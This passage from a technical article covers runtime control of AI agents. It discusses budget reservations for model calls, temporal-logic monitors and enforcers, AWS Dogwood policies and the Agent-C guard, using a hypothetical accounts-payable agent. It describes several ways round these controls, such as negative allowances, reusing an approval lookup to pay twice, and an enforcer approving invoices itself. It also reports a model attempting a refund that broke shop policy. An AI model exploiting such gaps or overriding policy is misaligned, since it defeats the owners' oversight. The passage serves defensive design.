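| Python, shared budget with a lock and reservations | 60 | 0 of 30 | 1 | 23 |
| Rust, budget split three ways | 60 | 0 of 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Rust, budget split three ways | 100 | 0 of 30 | 3 | 69 |
| Rust, shared budget with a lock and reservations | 60 | 0 of 30 | 1 | 1 |

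The four zeros are not equally informative. The split budget of 60 stayed within its limit only because every call was refused, as each sub-agent got 20 units and had to reserve 31. With a budget of 100, even the faulty code could not have exceeded the limit, since the three calls used 69 units. The last version used a much shorter prompt that took 1 unit per call, so its three calls could not have reached 60 either. Khan acknowledges that the prompts differed. The Python version with a lock is therefore the clearest test, because it did some work and prevented an overrun that the same calls would otherwise have caused.

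Khan set the model's temperature to 0, which makes its output nearly the same each time, so the 30 trials are close to one trial repeated. They show how such code can fail but can't be used to estimate how often it does. With other budgets, the faulty version overspent exactly when the three calls together cost more than the budget, as expected.

The Rust versions with a split budget are instead meant to guard against a programmer forgetting the lock. Khan's library represents a budget as a value that the program can use only once. Splitting it uses up the original and produces new, smaller budgets. If a programmer then passes the original to a sub-agent, or tries to copy it, the compiler rejects the program. Khan translated the faulty pattern into Rust in three ways, and none compiled.

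This protection covers only Rust code within a single process, and most of the frameworks in the catalog use Python. It also doesn't itself reduce the bill. With one agent, a four-line Python counter that used the same cost estimates performed as well as the library. For the accounts-payable agent, a lock in the payment service would achieve the same result as the compiler's check, as long as every payment goes through that service.

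### Estimating a cost that is not yet known

The first step of a reservation is easy for supplier payments because the invoice states the amount. The price of a model call depends on the length of the reply, which isn't known in advance, so Khan's library reserves an upper bound. It estimates the input tokens from the size of the request in bytes, doubles that estimate for Anthropic's models as a safety margin, and adds the maximum reply length that the call permits.

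This default typically reserves four to six times the actual cost. Over 5,190 calls, the ratio of reserved to actual cost averaged 6.2 with a median of 2.5, so a minority of calls with very large reservations raised the average. Other calls cannot use the excess until the call settles. In the locked Python test, two calls would have cost 46 of the 60 units, but reserving 31 units for each would have required 62, so only one sub-agent could proceed.

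A trial with Rig, an agent framework written in Rust, shows the effect on a longer job. The agent had 40 tasks and a budget of $0.05. The library let it complete 22 tasks for $0.0404 and refused the other 18. The average task cost about $0.0018, but the library reserved 5.6 times the cost, so the next task needed a reservation of about $0.0104. The remaining $0.0096 was too little for that reservation, although it would have paid for about five more tasks.

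Better estimates reduce waste. Adjusting estimates based on past calls lowered the median ratio to 2.1. Counting the tokens exactly before each call lowered the ratio to between 1.0 and 1.1, but added roughly one to two seconds per call, which adds up to several minutes for an agent that makes hundreds of calls in a task.

The upper bound holds only if the provider bills for no more output than the call permits. Khan excludes reasoning models from the guarantee because they produce hidden reasoning tokens before they answer. Providers charge for these tokens, but according to Khan the usual limit on output does not cover them. If the software reserves enough for a reply of 500 tokens and the model first reasons for 8,000, the bill covers 8,500 output tokens, or 17 times the amount reserved for output. The check before the call therefore compares the budget with too low a number.

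Khan recommends controlling reasoning through the provider's own settings, such as a maximum number of thinking tokens, and keeping the reservation as a backup. Anyone who relies on reservations therefore has to check whether each model's output limit includes hidden reasoning. Early attempts to reserve a separate amount for reasoning were sometimes off by a factor of ten.

The guarantee also depends on the provider reporting usage correctly and keeping its prices unchanged during the session. If the software cancels a reply halfway, the provider's final usage report may never arrive. It is then safest to charge the whole reservation, as with a payment whose outcome is unknown.

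### Dividing a budget among sub-agents

When an agent delegates work to sub-agents, their spending has to count toward its limit. Agent libOS counts each use of a resource against the process that caused it and all of that process's ancestors. Suppose the accounts-payable agent has $5,000 and gives sub-agents X and Y a limit of $3,000 each. X pays $3,000 and Y pays $2,000, which brings the agent's total to $5,000. If Y then asks to pay another $1,000, it would still be within its own limit, but the agent's total would be $6,000, so the runtime refuses.

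The sub-agents' limits can add up to more than the agent has, and Y can spend money that X leaves unspent. But every payment must then check and update the agent's shared total, which again requires an indivisible step. Agent libOS does this for resources such as tool calls, tokens and processor time. Zhang states that its counts of model calls do not measure money spent, so somebody would have to add dollars as a separate resource.

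*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) takes the other approach. It is a Python library that limits an agent to the tools allowed at each stage of a task and tracks tokens, tool calls and dollars. When one agent hands work to another, the library subtracts the second agent's allowance from the first agent's budget. Suppose the accounts-payable agent splits its whole budget between X and Y, giving each $2,500. Neither can spend the other's money, so the library doesn't need to keep a shared total. But once X has paid $2,000, it cannot pay a $1,000 bill, even if Y spends nothing all day. Khan's library can merge leftover budgets again, which helps once a sub-agent has finished.

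Because of an error, version 0.0.3 of Concordat accepted negative allowances, which undid this protection. If an agent with $5,000 handed over −$1,000, the library raised the agent's own budget to $6,000. The same version let an agent continue after its dollar budget had run out. Version 0.0.4 corrected both errors and requires every amount to be finite and not negative. The library still has no data on model prices, so the application has to report each dollar amount to it.

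R1 could fail in the same way. The policy that limits each payment to $2,500 also permits a payment of −$2,000, which is below the limit. The payment tool would presumably reject it, but the log would already contain an authorized request for −$2,000, and a policy that adds up requests would lower the total by that amount. An agent that had spent $4,000 could then pay another $3,000. A Cedar policy that forbids amounts of zero or less would prevent this, and it needs no history because it checks only the current request.

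### Alerts, late limits and limits that refuse a call

A software "budget" may be only an alert that sends a message when spending passes a threshold, while the agent carries on until someone intervenes. The amount spent after the alert is roughly the rate of spending multiplied by the time until someone acts. An agent in a loop that makes two calls a second at $0.05 each spends $6 a minute. If the alert arrives at midnight and nobody reads it until 8 a.m., the agent will have spent another $2,880 by then.

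Other limits do block calls, but only after the total has exceeded the limit. Khan tested two such limits, one enforced by a function that adds up costs after each call and the other by LiteLLM, a proxy that passes calls to model providers. Both let through the call that broke the limit and blocked the next. The excess is small when calls are small and made one at a time, but many calls made in parallel can all get through, as with the three payments of $2,000.

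AgentCore's limits on tokens per minute also work partly after the fact. According to AWS, the gateway estimates the input tokens before it forwards a call and records the actual total once the reply is complete, so usage can exceed the limit for a while. The gateway applies request limits before it forwards anything. An operator can block all matching requests by setting the rate to zero, though the change may take up to 30 seconds to spread. An agent spending $6 a minute would spend $3 in that time, but an agent that pays suppliers could send several large payments.

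Limiting an agent's steps does not limit its spending, because a step can cost any amount. Khan ran the same retry loop with the step limits of three agent frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. All three overspent in all 30 trials, as did the two limits that check costs after the call. Khan's library, which reserves money before each call, stayed within the budget in all 30. In a similar test on other models, step limits let spending reach almost 14 times the budget.

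Providers can enforce some limits on their own servers, where a customer's faulty code cannot bypass them. Khan cites OpenAI's setting for maximum reply length, which limits each call but not the total across calls, and Amazon Bedrock's budget actions, which can cut off access when spending passes a threshold. For a company that uses one provider, Khan recommends these limits over the library. But they cannot enforce a total across several providers, and Bedrock's budget actions cannot give each agent in a session a separate budget.

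The owners of the accounts-payable agent should therefore check that any product they use to enforce R1 refuses a call before it runs and includes calls still in progress in its total. An alert at $4,000 can still be useful because it gives a person time to look at the day's payments before the agent reaches R4's $4,500 threshold.

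## Writing ordering rules in temporal logic and compiling them into monitors

R3 requires each payment to have an unused approval for the same invoice, given within the last hour. This wording doesn't specify whether the payment under review already counts as a use of the approval, when the hour ends, or what happens if two approvals arrive before the first payment. Temporal logic is a notation for statements about sequences of events, and anyone who writes R3 in it has to settle these points. Software can then turn the formula into a monitor, so nobody has to program the record-keeping by hand.

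### Four operators for the past

Past-time linear temporal logic adds operators about earlier events to the "and", "or" and "not" of ordinary logic:

| Operator | True at the current event if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| previously F | F was true one event ago | The last call opened the payroll file |
| once F | F is true now or was true at some earlier event | Somebody has approved a payment |
| historically F | F is true now and was true at every earlier event | The agent has never used the web browser |
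| F since G | G is or was true at some event, and F has been true at every event after it, including the current one | No email has gone out since the agent opened the payroll file |

With an arrow for "if … then", the ban on outside email after opening the payroll file becomes:

```
email_outside → not once open_payroll
```

A monitor does not have to search the trace to evaluate these operators. Havelund and Roşu, in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* (2002), use the fact that each value follows from the current event and the values one event earlier:

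```
once F         =  F now, or "once F" one event ago
historically F =  F now, and "historically F" one event ago
F since G      =  G now, or (F now, and "F since G" one event ago)
```

Their method turns a formula into a program that stores two bits for each part of the formula, its value at the previous event and its current value. At each event the program evaluates the parts from the smallest up to the whole formula, reports a violation if the whole is false, and copies the current values over the previous ones. One of their examples has nine parts, so its monitor needs 18 bits however long the trace becomes. The time per event depends only on the size of the formula.

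Havelund and Roşu developed the method at NASA to test software, and they accept that a monitor covers only the runs it observes, so it can't prove a program correct. This limitation matters less at an enforcement point, which checks every run as it happens.

Tools differ in how they define "previously" at the first event. Havelund and Roşu assume that nothing changed before monitoring began, so "previously F" takes the current value of F. In the logic behind MonPoly, a monitor described below, "previously F" is false at the first event. A rule against two payments in a row can be written as `pay → not previously pay`. If the log begins with a payment, that payment violates the rule under the first convention but not under the second.

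### From a formula to an automaton

The rule "no payment before any approval" is short enough to compile by hand:

```
historically (pay → once approve)
```

The monitor has to carry two values from one event to the next: whether anybody has approved anything, and whether the rule has held so far. Two bits have four combinations, but once the rule is broken the first bit no longer matters, so three states remain:

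| State | After "approve" | After "pay" |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting: no approval yet | Approved | Broken |
| Approved | Approved | Approved |
| Broken | Broken | Broken |

Other events leave the state unchanged. An enforcement point that uses this automaton denies any payment in the state "Waiting", so the automaton never reaches "Broken". Schneider's security automata would similarly stop the program at that point.

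Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, arrive at the same three states from a formula about the future, such as "no payment until an approval". Their own example is a C++ program that must not start threads before it has finished initializing. They build one automaton for the formula and one for its negation, combine them and remove redundant states. In the worst case, the monitor's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but for a standard collection of common specifications, almost all the monitors had fewer than 100 states and transitions.

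This rule is much weaker than R3 because one approval moves the automaton to "Approved" permanently, and any payment of any invoice passes after that.

### Leaving the current payment out

Suppose for a moment that there is only one invoice and approvals never expire. The obvious formula for R3 is then:

```
pay → (not pay since approve)
```

This denies every payment. "Since" requires "not pay" to be true at the current event as well, and the current event is a payment. AWS's cool-down rule has the same pitfall. The remedy is to evaluate the condition one event earlier:

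```
pay → previously (not pay since approve)
```

| Event | "Not pay since approve" before the event | Decision | "Not pay since approve" after the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | False | None needed | True |
| Pay | True | Allow | False |
| Pay | False | Deny | False |

### Adding the hour, the invoice number and sums

The full R3 needs two extensions. Metric temporal logic attaches a time window to an operator, so that `once[0, 60 min] F` means that F was true at some event in the last hour. First-order logic adds variables, so that `approve(i)` and `pay(i)` can refer to the same invoice i, whatever its number. The combination is metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL), which Dogwood also builds on. *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) describes MonPoly, a tool that checks logs against MFOTL formulas, either afterwards or as events arrive.

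Adding the one-hour limit to the last formula as `previously (not pay(i) since[0, 60 min] approve(i))` measures the approval's age at the previous event instead of at the payment. A quick test could easily miss this fault. Suppose a member of staff approves invoice 18 at 09:50 and the log records nothing more until the agent tries to pay it at 10:55. The previous event is the approval itself, when its age was zero, so the payment passes even though the approval is now 65 minutes old.

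Moving "previously" inside the formula corrects this:

```
for all i:  pay(i) → (not previously pay(i)) since[0, 60 min] approve(i)
```

The one-hour window now ends at the current payment, while the search for earlier payments stops at the event before it. Havelund and Roşu use the same shift to define their own operator, which is true if one thing has happened and another has not happened since.

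Here is the corrected rule on a short trace:

| Time | Event | Usable approvals before the event | Decision | Usable approvals afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:10 | Staff approve invoice 17 | None | None needed | Invoice 17, from 09:10 |
| 09:25 | Agent requests payment of invoice 17 | Invoice 17, from 09:10 | Allow | None |
| 09:40 | Agent requests payment of invoice 17 again | None | Deny | None |
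| 09:50 | Staff approve invoice 18 | None | None needed | Invoice 18, from 09:50 |
| 10:55 | Agent requests payment of invoice 18 | None, as the approval expired after 10:50 | Deny | None |

The monitor must not record a denied request as a payment. Doing so would make no difference at 09:40, because the approval is already gone. But suppose invoice 19 has a valid approval and R2 denies the payment because the agent has just made three others. If the monitor recorded `pay(19)` anyway, R3 would count the approval as used and deny the retry a few minutes later, although the supplier had received nothing. So the policy engine has to evaluate all the rules before any monitor records the payment.

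An ordinary monitor records every event it reads, even a request that is then denied. Hublet, Basin and Krstić (2022), in *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, describe a workaround that saves the monitor's state before each step, restores it if the step breaks a rule, and then feeds in only the events that nobody could have stopped. Their tool, EnfPoly, avoids the slow saving and loading, and ran 4 to 20 times faster than MonPoly with the workaround. The denied request can still go into the log under another name, such as `pay_denied`, for auditors or for a rule about repeated attempts.

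Under the formula, if two approvals for one invoice arrive before the first payment, that payment uses up both, because it falls between each approval and the second payment. Owners who want to approve two installments in advance need numbered approvals, with `approve(i, n)` and `pay(i, n)` in place of `approve(i)` and `pay(i)`.

R1 needs a sum. The MonPoly paper contains a close relative, a fraud rule under which no user may withdraw more than $10,000 in 30 days. In its sample log, Alice withdraws $6,000 on day 10 and again on day 30, and MonPoly reports a total of $12,000 for Alice on day 30. Charlie withdraws $11,000 in total, but the two withdrawals are 40 days apart, so MonPoly reports nothing. R1 follows the same pattern:

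```
total = sum of a over ( once[0, 24 h) pay(i, a) and position(k) )
total ≤ 5000
```

The window starts at zero, so the sum includes the current payment. R1 needs this, but R3 has to exclude it. The round bracket excludes a payment made exactly 24 hours earlier, which a square bracket would include. Basin and colleagues use a round bracket in their formula and a square one in the matching input file, but the example gives the same result either way because Alice's two withdrawals are only 20 days apart.

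The term `position(k)`, which MonPoly writes as `tp`, keeps the sum from counting identical payments only once. MFOTL collects results in sets, and a set contains each item only once. Two installments of $2,000 for invoice 1041 both produce the pair (1041, 2000), so without their positions in the log the sum would be $2,000 instead of $4,000. MonPoly also allows several events at one position, where identical payments would still merge, so each request should have its own position or a unique number.

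### What the monitor stores

A monitor for rules without data needs only a fixed amount of memory, as *Efficient runtime verification of first-order temporal properties* notes. If a rule refers to invoice numbers, the memory depends on how many the monitor has to keep. MonPoly evaluates a formula from the inside out and keeps tables of intermediate results, which it updates at each step. For R3, the main table holds the unused approvals from the last hour, so it needs at most about 200 rows if staff approve 200 invoices an hour.

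Rules without a time window can make the tables grow indefinitely. To enforce "never pay the same invoice twice", the monitor has to store the number of every invoice the agent has paid. At 1,000 invoices a month, that is 12,000 rows after a year, which any computer can handle, but the table has to be preserved through restarts and software updates for as long as the rule applies. The table can be kept after the log is deleted, because the monitor needs only the invoice numbers.

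In the worst case, MonPoly's memory use grows polynomially with the length of the trace. *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2008) proves a similar bound, based on the amount of data in the trace so far, for formulas that meet an additional restriction. Checking very long logs is still feasible. In a project with Google, a team split a log of more than 26 billion events into slices and checked the slices separately with MonPoly.

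MonPoly also rejects formulas whose intermediate results could be infinite. For example, "invoices without an approval" includes every number that no invoice has ever had. The owners can avoid this by writing the violation instead of the rule, as in "the agent pays invoice i, and i has no usable approval". Only the numbers of paid invoices can then match, so the result is finite.

Such a monitor may itself have bugs. In *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, Joshua Schneider, Basin and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove a simplified version of MonPoly's algorithm correct, and extracted a working program, VeriMon, from the proof. They tested other monitors against VeriMon and found discrepancies in the outputs. The first version of VeriMon supported only part of MonPoly's language. *A Formally Verified, Optimized Monitor for Metric First-Order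 Dynamic Logic* reports that VeriMon's successor, VeriMon+, supports the rest and adds sums, so a verified monitor can now check R1 as well as R3.

The proof covers only the step from a formula and a trace to a verdict. It doesn't show that the formula expresses what the owners want, so VeriMon would apply the faulty version of R3 as written and accept the 65-minute-old approval. It also doesn't show that the trace matches what the agent did. In *Instrumenting Runtime Enforcement*, Hublet, Basin and colleagues point out that developers have to make sure each action in the system reports the right event.

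The format of events can also cause errors. Tool calls usually arrive as JSON, a text format with named fields, while the original MonPoly expects flat lists such as `pay(1041, 2000)`. If a developer changes the conversion to put the amount first but doesn't update the policy, the monitor will treat the amount as the invoice number. Lima Graf, Krstić and Schneider found it error-prone to keep a conversion and its formulas consistent by hand in an earlier project. In *Metric First-order Temporal Logic with Complex Data Types*, they extended MonPoly to read JSON directly and refer to fields by name.

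### Verdicts that have to wait

A formula about the past has a definite value at every event. Suppose the owners also want the receipt for each payment filed within a day:

```
for all i:  pay(i) → eventually[0, 24 h] file(i)
```

If the agent pays invoice 17 at 09:25 on Monday, nobody can tell at noon whether it will file the receipt by the deadline of 09:25 on Tuesday. Bauer and colleagues argue that a monitor with only two verdicts would mislead its users here, so they define three. The verdict is "true" if the rule will hold however the trace continues, "false" if it will fail however the trace continues, and "inconclusive" otherwise. At noon the verdict for invoice 17 is inconclusive. It becomes true if the agent files the receipt at 16:00, and false if the deadline passes without one.

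The monitor can never return true for the whole rule, because the next payment might lack a receipt. Its verdict stays inconclusive until somebody breaks the rule. Without the 24-hour limit, the verdict would stay inconclusive forever, as it does for the rule that every payment must get a ledger entry.

MonPoly therefore accepts operators about the future only if they have a time limit, and it gives no result until it has read the log up to that limit. If nothing is logged after Monday evening, MonPoly will not report the missing receipt on Tuesday morning. A program that regularly writes a clock event to the log solves this.

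A gateway can't postpone its answer in the same way, because it has to allow or deny the payment at 09:25 on Monday.

### What an enforcer can stop, cause or only observe

An enforcer is a monitor that can also act on the system. Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, divide events into those the enforcer can prevent and those it can only observe, such as the ticking of a clock. They compare two rules:

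- After a failure, nobody may log in for three time units.
- Each request must lead to a delivery within three time units.

Both rules are safety properties. The enforcer can uphold the login rule because only a login can break it, and the enforcer can stop the login. It can't uphold the delivery rule because that rule is broken by the passage of time, which the enforcer can't stop. The same is true of a rule that a ledger entry is due within ten minutes.

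Basin and colleagues give an exact condition for when a rule is enforceable. Roughly, every violation must become certain at an event the enforcer can prevent. R1, R2 and R3 meet this condition because only a payment request can break them.

Hublet and colleagues add events that the enforcer can cause. In their example it controls a set of doors. It can stop a door from opening and can close an open one, but it can only observe that somebody has knocked. For the accounts-payable agent, the division might look like this:

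| Event | What the enforcer can do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent requests a payment | Suppress it | The request passes through the gateway |
| Somebody files a receipt | Cause it, if the enforcer can write to the archive | Filing needs no judgment |
| A person receives a warning | Cause it | The enforcer can send the message itself |
| A member of staff approves an invoice | Only observe it | The decision belongs to that person |
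| The bank confirms or rejects a payment | Only observe it | The bank acts outside the system |
| The clock advances | Only observe it | Nobody can stop it |

The owners should treat this table as part of the policy. If they listed approvals as events the enforcer can cause, the enforcer could satisfy R3 by approving the invoice itself.

Hublet, Lima and colleagues (2025) observe in *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* that a rule of the form "if A, then B" is enforceable only if the enforcer can suppress A or cause B. For R3, it can suppress A, the payment. Hublet, Basin and Krstić prove that no program can decide for every formula whether it is enforceable, even among formulas that never depend on the future. But every enforceable formula that never depends on the future has an equivalent in a restricted form that a program can recognize. In that form, each description of a violation contains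 an event the enforcer can suppress or a missing event it can cause. R3 is already in this form because the description of its violation begins with a payment.

### Duties the agent may fail to perform

The receipt rule also begins with a payment, so an enforcer that can only suppress events could guarantee compliance by refusing every payment. But this would block payments even by an agent that files all its receipts.

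If the enforcer can file receipts, it can file a missing one itself. But EnfPoly acts only in response to an event, which is too late if the agent has stopped. *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues, 2024) lets the enforcer also act before each clock tick. One of its examples is a privacy rule that gives a company 30 days to delete a user's data on request. If the company has not deleted the data as the deadline approaches, the enforcer orders the deletion.

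Their later tool, EnfGuard, builds on this method. It keeps a queue of duties with deadlines, checks whether new events have fulfilled any of them, and causes the missing event when a deadline is about to pass. For invoice 17, it would queue "file the receipt by 09:25 on Tuesday" when the agent pays, and would file the receipt itself just before the deadline if the agent had not. EnfGuard also supports sums, so it could enforce R1 too. In tests on six sets of policies and logs, its maximum rate ranged from 1,000 to 10,000 events per second, far more than an agent making hundreds of calls per task would need.

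The rule has to give the enforcer the data for the event it causes. Suppose each receipt must include the bank's confirmation number, and the owners write "there is a number c such that the receipt for i with number c goes on file". The method from 2024 makes such a statement true by choosing some value for c, so the enforcer could file a receipt with a made-up number. It is better to start the duty when the bank confirms the payment:

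```
for all i, c:  confirm(i, c) → eventually[0, 24 h] file(i, c)
```

The enforcer then copies the number from the trace. If the bank never confirms, this duty never begins, so the owners need another rule that alerts a person when a payment has no confirmation.

The silence of the approval service in R4 can also become a duty with a deadline. Each reply from the service starts a new period of two minutes, within which there must be either another reply or a handover:

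```
reply → eventually(0, 2 min] (reply or handover)
```

The rule has to count the start of a payment run as a reply, or it would miss a service that never answers. The enforcer can cause the handover message, but it can only observe whether a person reads it.

Acting just before a deadline works only under two conditions, which Hublet and colleagues take over from earlier research. The enforcer has to receive events in the order in which they happened, and it has to be fast enough:

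time between ticks > system's processing time + 2 × message time + enforcer's processing time

If these take 100, 2 × 50 and 100 milliseconds, they fit easily between the ticks of a clock that ticks once a second. If the archive sometimes needs five minutes to accept a receipt, the owners should set the enforcer's deadline well before the real one.

Some duties are beyond the enforcer, such as explaining in writing why the agent paid an unusual invoice. In that case the owners can replace the rule about the future with one about the past, which makes further payments depend on the overdue task:

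```
for all j:  pay(j) → there is no i with
                     (not explain(i)) since[more than 24 h] pay_unusual(i)
```

This rule is enforceable because only a payment request can break it. It stops all payments once an explanation is more than a day late, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent ever writes one. Together with R1, it limits unexplained payments to roughly $5,000.

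## Policy languages and guards that read an agent's history

Dogwood, which AWS released in August 2026, brings the kind of temporal logic that MonPoly uses into a commercial gateway for agents. The owners of the accounts-payable agent can write R3 as a Dogwood policy, while AgentCore keeps the history and evaluates the rule. Researchers have built guards that use the history in other ways. Agent-C checks a tool call while the model is still producing it, and ContrAgent compiles rules into automata.

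### How a Dogwood policy reads the past

Every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy, and permits and forbids combine as they do in Cedar. Dogwood adds a second kind of condition. Cedar's `when` clause tests the current request, while a `when temporal` clause tests the events of the session. AWS defines three kinds of event:

| Event | When AgentCore records it | Data from the call |
|---|---|---|
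| `request` | It authorizes a call | Inputs |
| `response` | The tool returns successfully | Inputs and outputs |
| `error` | A policy denies the call, or the tool fails | Inputs |

Each event also carries the caller, the gateway and the session identifier.

A policy selects events by tool, by kind and by the values of their fields. The condition `formerly within 1h` is true if a matching event occurred in the last hour. `since within 1h` has the usual meaning of "since", with a time limit, and `count` and `sum` work on all matching events in a window. R1 looks like this if a gateway target called Payables offers the payment tool, with GATEWAY-ARN standing for the gateway's AWS identifier:

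```
forbid (
    principal,
    action == AgentCore::Action::"Payables___pay_invoice",
    resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"GATEWAY-ARN"
)
when temporal {
    exists (requested: Long).
        (sum payment for (payment: Long), (t: Timepoint).
            where (formerly within 24h (
                AgentCore::Action::"Payables___pay_invoice"::request{
                    eventResource: resource,
                    input.amount: payment
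                } && tp(t)))) == requested
        && requested > 5000
};
```

The condition is true when `requested`, the sum of the amounts requested in the last 24 hours, is greater than 5,000. The term `tp(t)` keeps equal payments separate, as `position(k)` does in the MonPoly version. `Long` holds only whole numbers, so a tool that accepts cents should take all amounts in cents, with a limit of 500,000. The summed field must be an input of the tool, so the rule adds up what the agent asked to pay, even if the bank reports a different amount.

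Cedar still makes the final decision, and it still has no memory. As InfoQ explains, Dogwood translates each temporal condition into a field in Cedar's context and fills that field from the history. For the $2,000 payment at 15:00, after two earlier payments of $2,000, the steps are roughly these:

1. The engine adds the current request to the events of the session.
2. It adds up the three requests and gets $6,000, so the temporal condition is true.
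3. It writes "true" into the context field that stands for this condition.
4. Cedar reads the field, finds that the forbid policy matches and denies the payment.

### R3 as a Dogwood policy

AWS's pattern for single-use approvals permits a transfer if none has completed since the latest approval. To turn this into R3, the owners have to match the invoice number in both parts of the condition. Suppose Payables also offers a tool called `get_approval`, which returns the staff's decision on an invoice:

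```
permit (
    principal,
    action == AgentCore::Action::"Payables___pay_invoice",
    resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"GATEWAY-ARN"
)
when temporal {
    !AgentCore::Action::"Payables___pay_invoice"::response{
        eventResource: resource,
        input.invoiceId: context.input.invoiceId
    }
    since within 1h AgentCore::Action::"Payables___get_approval"::response{
        eventResource: resource,
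        input.invoiceId: context.input.invoiceId,
        output.approved: true
    }
}
when { context.input.amount <= 2500 };
```

If the first part left out the invoice number, a payment of invoice 17 would use up the approval for invoice 18. If the second part left it out, the approval for invoice 17 would allow a payment of invoice 18.

The last line repeats the limit of $2,500 per payment because the owners have to delete the Cedar policy from the start of this example, which permits any payment up to that amount. One matching permit is enough to allow a payment, so if they kept the old policy beside the new one, the agent could pay without any approval. R1 doesn't have this problem because it is a forbid.

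The owners also need a plain permit for `get_approval`. Without it, the engine would deny each lookup and record it as an error. The payment policy would then never have a response to match, so the agent could not pay anyone.

The pattern has a more serious weakness if the approval tool only looks up a decision that staff made elsewhere. AgentCore records the lookup, which is a tool call, but not the decision. An agent could look up the approval for invoice 1041, pay, look up the same approval again and pay again, because the second lookup counts as a new approval. The hour also starts at the lookup, so an approval that was already 59 minutes old could release a payment almost an hour later.

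Numbered approvals fix the repeated use. The approval tool returns a number, the payment call has to cite it, and the permit gets one more line in its second part, `output.approvalId: context.input.approvalId`. A forbid then limits each number to a single payment request:

```
forbid (
    principal,
    action == AgentCore::Action::"Payables___pay_invoice",
    resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"GATEWAY-ARN"
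)
when temporal {
    exists (n: Long).
        (count for (t: Timepoint).
            where (formerly within 24h (
                AgentCore::Action::"Payables___pay_invoice"::request{
                    eventResource: resource,
                    input.approvalId: context.input.approvalId
                } && tp(t)))) == n
        && n > 1
};
```

AWS's pattern allows two simultaneous payments to share an approval. This policy also prevents that, because it counts requests. However, a payment that fails at the bank still uses up its approval, so staff have to approve the invoice again. To enforce the age limit, the approval service could confirm an approval for only 55 minutes, and the window in the permit could be cut from one hour to five minutes.

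A company may want two people to approve a large invoice. AWS warns that `count` counts events, not different people, so two approvals from the same manager would meet the requirement. InfoQ lists `count_distinct_within`, which counts different values, among Dogwood's standard macros, but AWS mentions only `count` and `sum` in its overview of AgentCore's operators.

Dogwood can express part of R4. A forbid rule that adds up completed payments and matches once they reach $4,500 would stop new payments at 90% of the budget, but the handover still needs another program. According to InfoQ, AWS plans to add rules to the language about what must eventually happen and about handovers between agents.

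### Quotas and the loss of automated analysis

AWS allows 25 temporal policies per policy engine, three temporal operators per policy and a window of at most 24 hours per condition. The accounts-payable agent needs only a handful of policies, so the first two limits hardly affect it. But the 24-hour limit prevents a policy from banning payments to suppliers whose bank details the agent changed in the past week. Larger users could also reach the limit of 25 policies. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* that LoanLogics, a mortgage software company, wants its agents to follow thousands of policies that lenders receive from agencies, investors and banks. Many of those presumably concern single decisions and don't depend on an agent's history.

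Dogwood is open source, so a company can run it outside AgentCore. But according to InfoQ, AWS said at the release that its reference interpreter was for exploring and testing the language, not for authorization in production. AWS has since introduced the Dogwood Local Engine and Strands Box, a sandbox for agents that uses Dogwood. The August warning was about the interpreter, so anyone who chooses one of these newer tools should check its own terms.

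The greater drawback is that Cedar's automated analysis doesn't support temporal conditions. AWS argues that controls on agents can only scale if the policies are easier to reason about than the agent's behavior. Two of its examples for Dogwood show how quickly policies become hard to reason about. One allows the agent to transfer money only after looking up the account, and the other allows it to look up a balance only after requesting a transfer. Each example also unconditionally permits the tool that has to run first.

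If a company installed both examples in full, the unconditional permits would allow everything, and neither restriction would have any effect. If it then removed the unconditional permits, neither tool could ever run, because each would require the other to have run first. Analyzing single requests can't reveal this second fault, because each condition could be true for some history. Only analyzing whole sequences shows that no permitted sequence makes either condition true.

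AWS has begun to offer such an analysis. Its Greenlight service, in preview since December 2026, uses a language model to draft rules and automated reasoning to flag those that conflict. Before a team accepts a change, Greenlight also shows which scenarios and recorded calls the change would block, according to Pogorelec. Approved policies go to an AgentCore gateway or to Strands Box. In CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), the analyst Frank Dickson describes a solver that searches every order in which an agent could call its tools for one that breaks a rule. The rules can depend on what has already happened in the task.

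If this works for Dogwood policies in general, it restores much of what the language lost. Dickson also points out the analysis's limits. It assumes that tools report truthfully what they did, so the proof does not cover an approval service that wrongly returns "approved". Some checks end without a result. The analysis can show that a set of rules is consistent but not that it is the right set. In R3, for example, the solver would have no basis for flagging an approval window of 60 hours instead of 60 minutes.

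In *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, Raman (2026) writes that NVIDIA is adopting Cedar for OpenShell, its sandbox for agents, partly because software can always determine how two Cedar policies compare. Raman presents temporal policies as a coming addition.

### Agent-C: checking a call while the model writes it

A gateway can check a call only after the model has generated it. If the gateway denies the call, the agent has to read the error and try something else. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks the call while the model is generating it, so that the model can produce a different call before anything reaches a tool.

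Its rules use predicates such as `Before`, `After`, `Forall` and `Exists`. R3 might look like this:

```
before(
    pay_invoice(invoice=i), True,
    a:get_approval(invoice=j),
    i == j && output(a) == "approved"
           && state(approval_unused(i)) == true
)
```

This requires an earlier call to `get_approval` for the same invoice, with the answer "approved". The `True` in the second line means the rule covers every payment. The `state` term calls a function that reads the payment tool's data without changing it, and the tool's developers have to supply that function. An event in Agent-C consists of a tool, its arguments, the state just before the call and the output. It has no clock time, so the one-hour limit would also have to come from such a function. Part of the rule would then be outside the policy, as with a running total in Cedar's context.

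These functions also let Agent-C enforce rules that depend on more than the history. In one test case, a customer who had paid by credit card asked for a refund to PayPal and threatened to complain if the agent refused. The shop's policy allowed refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund even though its prompt contained the policy. With Agent-C, a function compared the two payment methods, and the agent refused the refund and passed the case to a person.

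For open-weight models, where the software can see the probability of each next token, the check works as follows:

1. The model generates the name of a tool and then its arguments, one at a time. If an argument has the wrong type, the software goes back and has the model generate it again.
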